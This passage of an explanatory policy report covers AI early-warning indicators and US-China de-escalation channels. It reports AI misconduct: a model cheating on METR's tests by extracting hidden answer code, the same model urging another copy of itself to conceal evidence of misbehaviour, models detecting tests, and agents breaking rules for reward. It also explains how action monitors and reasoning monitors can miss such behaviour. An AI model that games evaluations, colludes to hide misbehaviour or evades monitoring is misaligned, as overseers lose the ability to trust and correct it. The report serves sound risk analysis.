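# Early-warning indicators and de-escalation mechanisms for AI risk between rival powers

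## How AI could bring rival powers into conflict

Early-warning indicators of AI risk are measurements whose changes suggest, before harm occurs, that advanced AI is becoming more dangerous. De-escalation mechanisms, such as a direct line between two capitals or a duty to report certain events, keep an accident or a false suspicion from growing into a conflict. The United States and the Soviet Union developed many such mechanisms for nuclear weapons during the Cold War. Interest in adapting them to AI centres on the United States and China, which are nuclear-armed rivals and lead in the technology. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*) and to set up a channel for AI incidents. The channel was still under development on 12 November (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Develop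 Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*).

### The technology and its makers

Frontier models are the most capable AI models of their day. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) defines frontier AI by its capabilities, not by a fixed level of size or computing power, so the models that qualify change as the technology advances. Developers train these models on very large amounts of data, and the models can do many kinds of work, from writing software to answering questions in biology. An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks, uses tools such as a web browser, and needs little human intervention. Unlike a chatbot, whose mistakes stay on the screen until a person acts on them, an agent can mistakenly change files on a computer in another country, which matters considerably for relations between states.

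Most of these models come from private companies. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the university's yearly AI Index, reports that industry produced more than 90% of notable new models in 2025, and counts 59 notable models from the United States and 35 from China. Industry's lead is largely due to cost. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres. Companies can raise such sums because they expect to sell one general-purpose model to customers in every industry.

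Governments developed nuclear weapons themselves, so they had the facts from the start. With AI, a government may learn of a dangerous malfunction later than the company responsible for it. Lee and Hedlin note in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government, although some US states have passed reporting laws. China's government has wide authority over its technology companies but divides oversight among several agencies. Stanford HAI also finds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, dataset sizes or training time of several of their largest systems.

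Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as damage to labour markets. This classification does little to explain how harm leads to disputes between governments. This section describes four ways that can happen, starting each account with an invented scenario.

### An accident that crosses a border

In one hypothetical case, an American company sets an AI agent to test the company's network for security holes. Because of a mislabelled address, the agent enters the control system of a port in eastern China, where it runs the same tests and stops the cranes for nine hours. By evening, Chinese investigators have traced the intrusion to American servers. The company needs two days to work out what its agent did, and until then the US government can't explain the intrusion to China.

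*Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from Tsinghua University, warns that as AI systems become more autonomous and opaque, governments may find it harder to tell a technical malfunction from unintended escalation or a deliberate attack, and that this doubt could itself be destabilising in a crisis. Such a malfunction is plausible. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the investigations of the Hugging Face incident, a break-in by agents that OpenAI was testing, as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of a reward. The gravest such accident is loss of control, in which a system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot promptly stop it.

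If tests show that AI agents exceed their limits, the developer has reason to keep them off the open network. If an accident still causes damage, the rival government needs an explanation within hours. Few countries seem ready to provide one. The World Internet Conference examined 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

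However, its definition of an AI incident would be a poor basis for deciding when one government should call another. It includes any event in which AI directly or indirectly causes injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of rights or loss of property, so it covers many small mishaps but excludes near misses. A better definition for governments is a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, misuse or unexpected behaviour causes or threatens serious harm.

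### A third party's attack and the wrong suspect

In a hypothetical case, a criminal gang downloads a Chinese open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can copy, removes its safeguards, and uses it to shut down hospital computers in three American states for ransom. The gang is in neither country, but the servers it uses and the model's maker are in China. Within a day, members of Congress are demanding retaliation against Beijing.

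Jake Sullivan, national security adviser to President Biden, expects that as AI spreads, terrorists and other non-state groups will gain new bioweapons, drones that strike with little notice and the ability to paralyse infrastructure with cyberattacks (*China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, 2026). *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) adds the possibility of whole classes of weapons whose origin is very hard to trace.

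The third party may also be a government at war that would welcome a great power on its side. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, break the path from a small war to a great-power war into four factors and multiply them:

risk = rate of smaller conflicts × share that draw in great powers on opposite sides × share of those that escalate × (1 − share that diplomacy defuses)

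Kempkey and colleagues do not estimate the four factors, but invented numbers can show how they multiply. Suppose that 10 of every 100 small wars draw in great powers, and that 2 of those 10 begin to escalate. If diplomacy defuses half of the escalating cases, one small war in 100 ends in a great-power war. If it defuses nine in ten, the figure falls to one in 500. Kempkey and colleagues count no such outcome during the Cold War, though a looser definition would include Korea, where American and Chinese troops fought each other. They credit communication between the superpowers, decision times measured in hours, and nuclear red lines that both sides recognised. They think AI may make small wars more likely to draw in great powers and then to escalate. They also think it may weaken diplomacy, partly because faked images and disinformation corrupt the information that crisis talks depend on.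 They are confident about the direction of these changes but make no claim about their size.

A state falsely accused of an attack most needs to send the other side evidence it can examine. A denial alone does little, since a guilty government would also deny responsibility. Warning officials in advance that freely available models can carry out such an attack also helps, though less, because they would then consider more suspects from the start.

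### Military systems that misread each other

Suppose two uncrewed patrol boats from rival navies meet at night, and one swerves to avoid a fishing net. The other boat's software classifies the swerve as the start of an attack and jams the first boat's radio link. Cut off from its operators, the first boat follows its stored instructions and fires. The exchange takes eleven seconds, and both admirals learn of it only after it is over.

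*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie et al., 2023), the proceedings of a workshop held by OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley, argues that uncertainty about how algorithms will behave makes it harder for states to signal to their adversaries, which makes fighting more likely even when neither side wants it. The paper calls this "unintentional conflict". It uses "inadvertent escalation" for cases in which leaders or operators make a situation worse by using an AI system inappropriately.

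Speed is the main concern. Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would hasten the automation of warfare and leave less time for decisions in a crisis, and that some state might even let a machine launch nuclear weapons. Several nations have given assurances that they won't do this, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep those assurances, and cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating launch decisions. They also report the opposing argument that AI could reduce miscalculation because it may be less prone than frightened officials to emotion and faulty reasoning. It is unclear which effect would be stronger, and better reasoning would help little in an encounter between two boats whose software has to act before any official can assess the situation.

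Measuring the progress of frontier models would not have helped the two navies either, since a patrol boat can run on ordinary software. Preventing this kind of conflict requires communication between the two sides. It is most useful before an incident, when they can agree on rules of conduct so that both navies interpret a sudden turn the same way. If one side does fire, a call can still prevent further shots.

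### Fear of a rival's decisive lead

Suppose satellite photographs show a rival's new data centre, and an intercepted memo claims that the AI systems inside now do most of the research on their own successors. The memo is an exaggerated sales pitch to investors, but analysts tell the president, with low confidence, that within six months the rival might be able to locate all her missile submarines. Her advisers propose wrecking the data centre's power supply before that happens.

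This fear rests on the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI, the better systems improve it faster, and the process ends in superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. (The US government's new term for AI, "super intelligence" or SI, does not imply this level of capability.) *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* suggests that a gap of several months could then bring a massive strategic advantage, and that such a gap could lead to strikes on a rival's AI infrastructure. Preventive sabotage means damaging a rival's AI project to stop it from reaching a feared capability.

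States have gone to war before to forestall a rival's rise, but Rendall and colleagues give good reasons to doubt that they would do so over AI. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Cyberattacks might fail to stop a rival's programme, and bombing a data centre in the United States or China would mean attacking a nuclear power over something that looks harmless. Some analysts also expect that countermeasures would protect submarines and missiles even against superintelligence, or that espionage would quickly erase any lead. On the other hand, the paper notes that Washington risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis to avoid a strategic disadvantage, and that Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is already a point of dispute. This is the most conjectural of the four routes, but a government that mistakenly believed its rival had a lead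 could be just as quick to act as one facing a real lead.

A reassuring message from the rival does little to calm a government in this state of mind, because a rival on the verge of a breakthrough would send one too. A reliable measurement of the rival's progress could calm the president, but it could also alarm her if it showed that the rival was close to a breakthrough.

### Arms control and confidence-building measures

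Arms control limits capabilities, for example by capping the number of missiles or banning tests above a certain size. Confidence-building measures reduce misunderstanding about capabilities without limiting them. Shoker and colleagues give the examples of hotlines for nuclear crises, foreign observers at military exercises and agreed rules for how hostile navies behave at sea. The Treaty on Conventional Forces in Europe did both by capping the number of tanks and requiring its members to exchange data on their forces.

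Confidence-building measures are easier to agree on than treaties because they are often voluntary, can start small, and put less of a government's standing at risk. For the same reasons, they are easy to abandon. States rarely accept limits on their own capabilities without some guarantee that their adversaries will do the same, and that guarantee is hard to provide for AI. Sullivan observes that inspectors can detect the signatures of missiles and warheads, but that it is harder to count algorithms and harder still to establish everything one of them can do. Peaceful and military uses are also much harder to separate than they are for nuclear technology, since the same model may serve a chemistry laboratory and an army.

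Shoker and colleagues suggest that rivals could share safety research and withhold performance research, because the two are separate pursuits. They are harder to separate for warning signs. A test score for how well a model finds software flaws is a safety result, but a rival could also use it to judge how good a cyber weapon the model would make.

Measures that only reduce misunderstanding are suited to cases like the stray agent, the falsely accused state and the two patrol boats, where neither government wanted a fight. They help least when a government fears that its rival is about to gain a decisive lead. If that fear is correct, there is no misunderstanding to clear up, and only a limit on the capability would remove the government's reason to act.

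### The basic terms, by way of a river

Two towns that distrust each other share a river across a border. The upstream town has a gauge on its bridge that measures the water's height. That height is an indicator, an observable quantity whose change is evidence that a danger is growing. The towns have agreed that when the water reaches four metres, the upstream mayor will open a relief channel and telephone downstream. Four metres is the threshold, the value set in advance at which a stated response is due. The call is a notification, a message from one government to another that a defined event has happened or is about to happen. The phone line, with a named person at each end who will answer at any hour, is a crisis channel.

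The towns have also declared that neither may ever cut a dike to drain its own fields into the other's. This is a red line, an act or capability that a party declares unacceptable whether or not anyone can measure it. Presidents Biden and Xi drew such a line in November 2024 when they affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Few people would disagree with that statement, but Sullivan recalls that it took more than a year to negotiate.

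A state would be foolish to rely on a rival's word about its AI systems. Verification means checking a party's statements or compliance by means that do not depend on its word. A state can send inspectors or, if the rival refuses them, use its own satellites, sensors and other remote methods, which are known as national technical means. A false alarm is a warning of an event that does not happen, and a missed alarm is a failure to warn of one that does.

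Early warning is harder for AI than for floods. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous capabilities could escape detection before release, whereas reading a river gauge does not change the water level. A company or government may also gain a great deal from the capability that alarms a rival power, while an upstream town gains nothing from high water.

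This raises three questions. The first is whether measurements of AI can give warning in time. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which capabilities grow quickly but evidence about their risks comes slowly. A government that acts early may therefore entrench ineffective measures, while one that waits for proof may leave its people exposed. The second question is whether rivals can agree on the measurements and check each other's figures when AI "escapes easy counting", as Rendall and colleagues put it. The third is whether Cold War channels suit a technology whose accidents may begin inside a private company, at machine speed, before either government knows there is anything to report.

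## What can be measured, and how early it warns

A measurement can serve as a warning indicator if it meets four conditions. A higher reading has to mean that harm has become more likely. The measurement has to change early enough for a government to act before the harm happens. Officials have to be able to read it in time, which rules out figures that companies keep private. It also has to be hard to distort, whether by a developer with a product to sell, a government hiding its progress, or a model that behaves better when it detects a test.

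Few measurements meet all four conditions. A company orders chips years before it trains a dangerous model on them, but it would place the same order to serve more customers. A model that breaks out of its test environment is far better evidence of danger, but the harm may follow within hours. Between these extremes, analysts can measure what finished models can do and how much of AI research the models do themselves.

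### Chips, computing power and electricity

Training a frontier model takes specialised chips, a data centre and a great deal of electricity, and these inputs give the earliest warning. Chan, Winter and colleagues point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that hardware improvements typically depend on years of manufacturing and construction, whereas a company can put better software to use almost at once. The inputs are also hard to hide, because a large data centre is visible from the air.

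Measures of computing power track the danger only loosely, because better algorithms get more out of the same chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match OpenAI's GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. A threshold set in computing power therefore loosens every year unless someone lowers it. A country's total stock of chips is also a poor guide. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found in May 2026 that frontier developers did not yet use most AI computing power (*Our latest work*).

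Observers who track only inputs can miss faster AI progress. A government that watched only Anthropic's training compute over the past year would have noticed nothing unusual, but in November 2026 METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration.

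Much of the hardware for an intelligence explosion may already be in place. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a researcher a full working day. That output is equivalent to the work of 20 million researchers, with an uncertainty of a factor of ten either way. The estimate assumes models that match expert researchers and cost no more to run than today's. If skill is the main thing missing, counting chips won't reveal when models acquire it.

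### METR's time horizon

Capability tests measure skill directly, but most soon become too easy to track further progress. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that models reach top scores within months on tests that designers expected to stay hard for years. METR's time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), has no built-in maximum. It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

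METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures the length of a task. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to complete tasks as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For some tasks it has to use expert estimates instead. Each task is self-contained and has a result that a computer can check. METR then gives the model six attempts at every task.

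The last step turns these successes and failures into one number. METR fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. The curve uses the logarithm of task length, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* notes, so each doubling counts as an equal step, whether from one minute to two or from eight hours to sixteen. One way to write it is:

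P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the length of the task, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability of success is one half. A hypothetical model with a 50% horizon of 120 minutes and b = 0.7 would have a 67% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 33% chance of completing a four-hour task. Its 80% horizon would be only about 30 minutes, so the 50% figure reported in headlines is much longer than the tasks the model could complete reliably.

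In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) questions whether each doubling of a model's time horizon is an equal step. Fithian re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks with a more flexible curve, and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks but elsewhere rises almost linearly with the logarithm of task length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Models whose horizons crossed the 2-to-30-minute range seemed to improve faster than they did. This matters less for comparisons among recent models, whose horizons are well above 30 minutes.

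A two-hour horizon refers to how long a task would take a person, and the model usually finishes much sooner. A model with that horizon still can't do every two-hour job. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours long, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR compares its human workers to new hires or freelancers who don't know the project. It also finds that models do substantially worse when their work is judged as a whole instead of by an automatic check.

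### Too few long tasks, and a model that cheated

By spring 2026 the best models were too capable for METR's test to measure well. METR gave an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of "at least" 16 hours, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes as the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, citing the news site The Decoder, reports a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours and explains that only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. METR needs both failures and successes to locate the midpoint of the curve, and with so few long tasks, one or two lucky results can shift it substantially.

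OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol caused a different difficulty in June 2026. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. By cheating METR means that a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses forbidden methods instead of solving the task. In one case Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) scored the results in three ways:

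| How METR treats cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none given |

Counting the attempts as failures assumes that Sol could not have solved those tasks honestly. Leaving them out removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and counting them as successes gives Sol credit for work it did not do. METR considered none of the three values robust. It concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models, based partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and partly on the long-term trend. The trend is weak evidence for that conclusion, because an early-warning test is meant to detect when a model departs from the trend.

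METR published new results on 20 November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Researchers have to decide what is worth studying, so a long time horizon on checkable software tasks may exaggerate how close AI is to running a research programme.

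Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data that OpenAI and Google released on their own use of AI. Between June and October 2026, the length of the real internal tasks that OpenAI's models could complete with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. This series covers only a few months at one company, and Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which had not released figures of the same quality. But the data describe actual research work, and they are consistent with METR's finding that models do worse on messier tasks.

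### How much warning a trend gives

To turn a reading into a lead time, officials need a threshold and a trend. Suppose a government sets its threshold at a working month, or 167 hours, because a model that can finish month-long projects might run much of AI research alone. From 16 hours, the horizon has to double about 3.4 times, since log₂(167 ÷ 16) ≈ 3.4. How long that takes depends on which doubling time the government believes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found about seven months since 2019, Newsroom America gives four months, and the January update by METR (2026) gives 89 days for the period since 2024. It also depends on where in its confidence interval Mythos Preview really was:

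| Starting horizon | Doubling every 89 days | Every four months | Every seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 hours | 13 months | 17 months | 30 months |
| 16 hours | 10 months | 14 months | 24 months |
| 55 hours | 5 months | 6 months | 11 months |

All nine figures are for the same model and threshold. The uncertainty is greater for GPT-5.6 Sol. At a four-month doubling time, its 11.3-hour score leaves nearly 16 months of warning and its 71-hour score leaves five. Its score of over 270 hours leaves none, because the model would already have passed the threshold.

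Trends also change. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in the group's own capability index to April 2024, and a 40% acceleration in METR's series to October 2024. Suppose a government plans on a seven-month doubling time and expects 24 months of warning. If the doubling time falls to four months half a year later, the government gets only about 16 months of warning in total. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's testing body, reported that models had moved ahead of its earlier trend in cyber tests.

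Changing the test can obscure the trend. When METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, it re-estimated scores for only 14 of the 33 previously scored models, partly because some of the others were no longer publicly available.

Part of the lead time passes before any official learns of a measurement. An evaluation takes METR at least one to two weeks, and its published chart covers only public models. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three models between July and October 2026 that it had not released by early November. If a company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, a ten-month warning shrinks to seven months.

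### How much of AI research AI does

AI research automation, the share or speed of AI development work that AI systems do themselves, bears most directly on the risk of an intelligence explosion. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of it, rating the company's research tasks on an Epoch AI scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL4, a person gives a general instruction and supervises while AI completes most of the task. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that the share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3, where AI does large parts of a task under close direction, or higher. Claude was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

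Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic took its evidence from internal work records, including Slack messages. Anthropic has acknowledged that its own models made the ratings. Outsiders can't repeat the exercise, and ratings that were too high would raise the index without any change in the work.

Even an accurate estimate of the share of research work AI does would not measure how much AI speeds up research. If AI finished 26% of the work instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, research overall would go only 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The true gain could be larger, because AI also speeds up work that people lead.

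Anthropic's staff report much bigger gains. According to The Indian Express, users of its most capable internal model estimated in informal polls that AI made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure from a few months earlier. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that staff put little effort into their answers, and that speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same factor.

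Researchers disagree widely about how to convert individual productivity gains into overall progress. Anthropic had earlier estimated that overall progress would double only if individual gains were roughly ten times those it observed. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, disputes this in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. It takes Anthropic's rule to require something like a 40-fold gain and guesses that fivefold would be enough, if each researcher really works that much faster. A measured 12-fold gain would therefore be well past the doubling point by Redwood's rule but far short of it by Anthropic's.

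Analysts can avoid the conversion by measuring the pace of progress directly. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many test results into one score, and Anthropic keeps its own version. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that scores on Anthropic's version have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Based on all its evidence, METR put the speed-up on well-specified tasks at a factor of about 2, and would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

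The figure is sensitive to how analysts calculate it. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across METR's alternative analyses, and 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. When the faster trend is assumed to begin can matter even more. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that Anthropic's similar analysis of Mythos Preview found a speed-up of 1.86 if the faster trend began with the model Opus 4.5 and 4.28 if it began with the later Opus 4.6.

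METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Taken literally, that share of the extra 0.9 means AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level. That would be consistent with Anthropic's public August report, which described AI's effect as "not yet" a factor of 2. The private version was less definite. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR derived a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its figures. The evidence of a large acceleration is good, but it covers barely a year and doesn't yet establish a sustained doubling due to AI alone.

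The result still surprised people who study the subject. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Anthropic's previous estimate, published with its model Haiku 5.5, was 1.7. METR's estimate is higher because it included models that Anthropic had not released. Observers who looked only at public models would have underestimated the change.

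METR considered it plausible, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The review was published on 5 November, so the public learned of the possible crossing almost four months afterwards. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended this in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details would give others a roadmap for going faster. Governments would have the same reason to withhold such evidence from a rival.

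### When faster research becomes self-sustaining

A doubled pace need not lead to an intelligence explosion. For that, the speed-up has to feed itself. Cunningham and colleagues express the strength of each link in this loop as an elasticity, the percentage change in a result that follows from a 1% change in its cause. Algorithmic progress keeps accelerating, with no extra people or chips, when:

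direct effect + (effect of algorithms on capability × effect of capability on discovery) > 1

The direct effect is the effect of existing algorithms on the discovery of new ones. In traditional industries, this kind of effect is well below 1 because good ideas become harder to find. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it is 0.4, that a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises capability by 0.5%, and that a 1% gain in capability raises the rate of discovery by 0.8%. The sum is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8, which is below 1, so the growth rate falls. If AI becomes more useful in research and a 1% gain in capability raises the rate of discovery by 1.4% instead, the sum is 1.1 and the growth rate rises on its own.

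Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate from existing data that the condition holds if each additional point on the Epoch index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They put the actual gain at about 9% per point since the launch of coding agents, so the loop is not yet self-sustaining, though it appears to be strengthening. Over 15 points, about what Anthropic's models gained in a year before the recent speed-up, 9% per point compounds to a 3.6-fold increase in productivity, while 15% compounds to an eightfold increase. However, the 9% figure is based on reported productivity gains among engineers, which are difficult to convert into overall progress.

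Chan and colleagues consider how fast progress would go if AI did all the research. If r, the returns to research effort, is above 1, progress accelerates because the growing automated workforce more than makes up for the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. The central estimates of r for three subfields of AI lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but the 90% interval extends below 1 for two of them. With average values, each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast as today after about 17 months, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes five weeks.

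By the same formula, the pace would have doubled after nine or ten months. A government that waited for the pace to double before acting would have seven or eight months until it reached ten times its starting level. This simple model ignores limits on computing power and data, which could lengthen the schedule considerably. The schedule also does not apply to Anthropic's present speed-up, since people still direct the research there.

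To detect the start of an intelligence explosion, Chan and colleagues propose that companies report the fraction of research contributions that AI systems produce and the rate at which algorithms become more efficient. They also ask companies to report incidents with internal systems and how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues ask for nearly the same data on algorithms, spending and AI's share of technical advances. The division of spending looks the most useful for a wary government, because an auditor can check accounts more easily than a rating of whether a person or an AI led a task.

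It is less clear what event these figures should warn of. Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less, while Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that they have no precise test for when an intelligence explosion has begun, so two governments could receive the same figures and disagree about whether one had started.

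### Deception, and reasoning that monitors can read

The danger from a capable model also depends on how it behaves and whether its operators can tell. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows why behaviour is a difficult indicator to use. In some of the incidents that OpenAI shared with METR, the model tried to tell another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR was partly reassured, because misconduct this open suggested that OpenAI would catch more serious problems too. If later models misbehaved much less, METR could become more worried, because the models might have learned to escape detection. A falling rate of detected deception could therefore mean that models are safer or that they are better at hiding it. The model's awareness of being tested adds to the problem, and METR observed Sol reasoning about the test environment.

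Records from real use are less artificial than tests. Raj reports that about 30,000 agents work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and that an automatic monitor checks every action before it takes effect. In August 2026 the monitor blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. That number can rise because agents behave worse, because they take on riskier work, or because Anthropic makes the monitor stricter. It also leaves out everything the monitor missed. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and people see about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. If the number of agents keeps growing faster than the number of human reviewers, the share that people see will fall even if the agents behave no differently.

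Monitoring is easier when a model writes out its reasoning (its "chain of thought") before it acts. METR approves of OpenAI's practice of not training its models against this text, because such training could push them to conceal their intentions. But even an accurate record becomes less useful as models need to write down less of their reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra without a chain of thought at roughly 15 to 40 minutes, and AISI found about 30 minutes on mathematics alone. The same group's earlier median forecast, from data up to April 2026, was that such horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

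Astra, released in September 2026, has probably reached the later figure about three years early. The estimate is rough because Astra scores close to the maximum on the available tasks. It measures only how much Astra can work out without writing down its reasoning, and is not evidence that Astra plans anything in secret. Tasks that take a person many hours still seem to require written reasoning, which a monitor can read. If this time horizon doubled every four months, as METR's ordinary time horizon has, it would grow from 30 minutes to an eight-hour working day in four doublings, or about 16 months. Models could then do a day's work without writing down their reasoning.

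## When a measured risk counts as unacceptable

American and Chinese officials could agree that a new model can do a full day's work without writing down its reasoning, and still disagree about whether to allow its release. A measurement describes what a system can do or how it behaves. Whether the risk is acceptable also depends on how much harm people will tolerate and what they would give up to avoid it.

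### Capability thresholds, risk thresholds and red lines

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or government has promised to respond. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, one way for a model to reach Critical is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI can test for this in a laboratory before anyone attacks a real system. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have published frontier safety policies, most of them American and none Chinese.

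A risk threshold limits the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. Suppose a model gives criminals a 1% chance each year of causing a blackout that kills 2,000 people. The expected harm is 20 deaths a year. If the developer restricts the dangerous functions to vetted users and the chance falls to 0.1%, the expected harm falls to 2 deaths a year, although the model is just as capable. A government with a limit of 10 expected deaths a year would reject the first release and accept the second. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) want AI developers to adopt such quantitative limits, as other high-risk industries do.

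A red line bans an act or a capability outright, so applying it doesn't require measuring a model's skill. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent figures, including ten Nobel laureates, called on governments to draw red lines for AI. According to SpaceDaily, these would be internationally agreed bans on uses that are too dangerous under any circumstances.

Some authors use "red line" to mean a measured limit instead. Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute, defines its red lines as "intolerable thresholds" and tests models against them. Two governments could therefore both endorse "red lines for AI" while one means a ban and the other means a test score.

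### What a measurement leaves undecided

*New paper prioritizing risks from AI* summarises a survey in which 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk. For 18 of them, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe in the next five years above 10% (about 2% a year) if the world carries on as it is. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* notes that a 10% chance over five years is "intolerable" under many risk frameworks. The people who wrote those frameworks, not the surveyed experts, made that judgement, and they made it long before the survey.

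The survey makes a judgement when it counts financial losses above $100 billion as a catastrophe, along with more than a million deaths. Single hurricanes have cost the United States that much money. A government might accept a 10% chance of such a loss for a technology that adds more than $100 billion to national income every year, yet refuse a 10% chance of a million deaths.

Benefits complicate the decision further. Suppose a model carries a 1% chance each year of an attack that kills 10,000 people, while its medical uses save 300 lives a year. Two governments could accept these figures and still disagree about whether to allow the model. The expected toll is 100 deaths a year, so a government that adds up lives would approve it, while one that refuses any risk of mass death above one in a thousand would ban it.

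Between rivals, the benefits and the harm may also fall in different countries. If all 300 people saved are American and the attack is equally likely to hit either country, China bears 50 expected deaths a year and gains nothing. Officials in the two countries could then sincerely disagree, with the Americans calling the risk acceptable and the Chinese calling it intolerable.

### An argument with four premises

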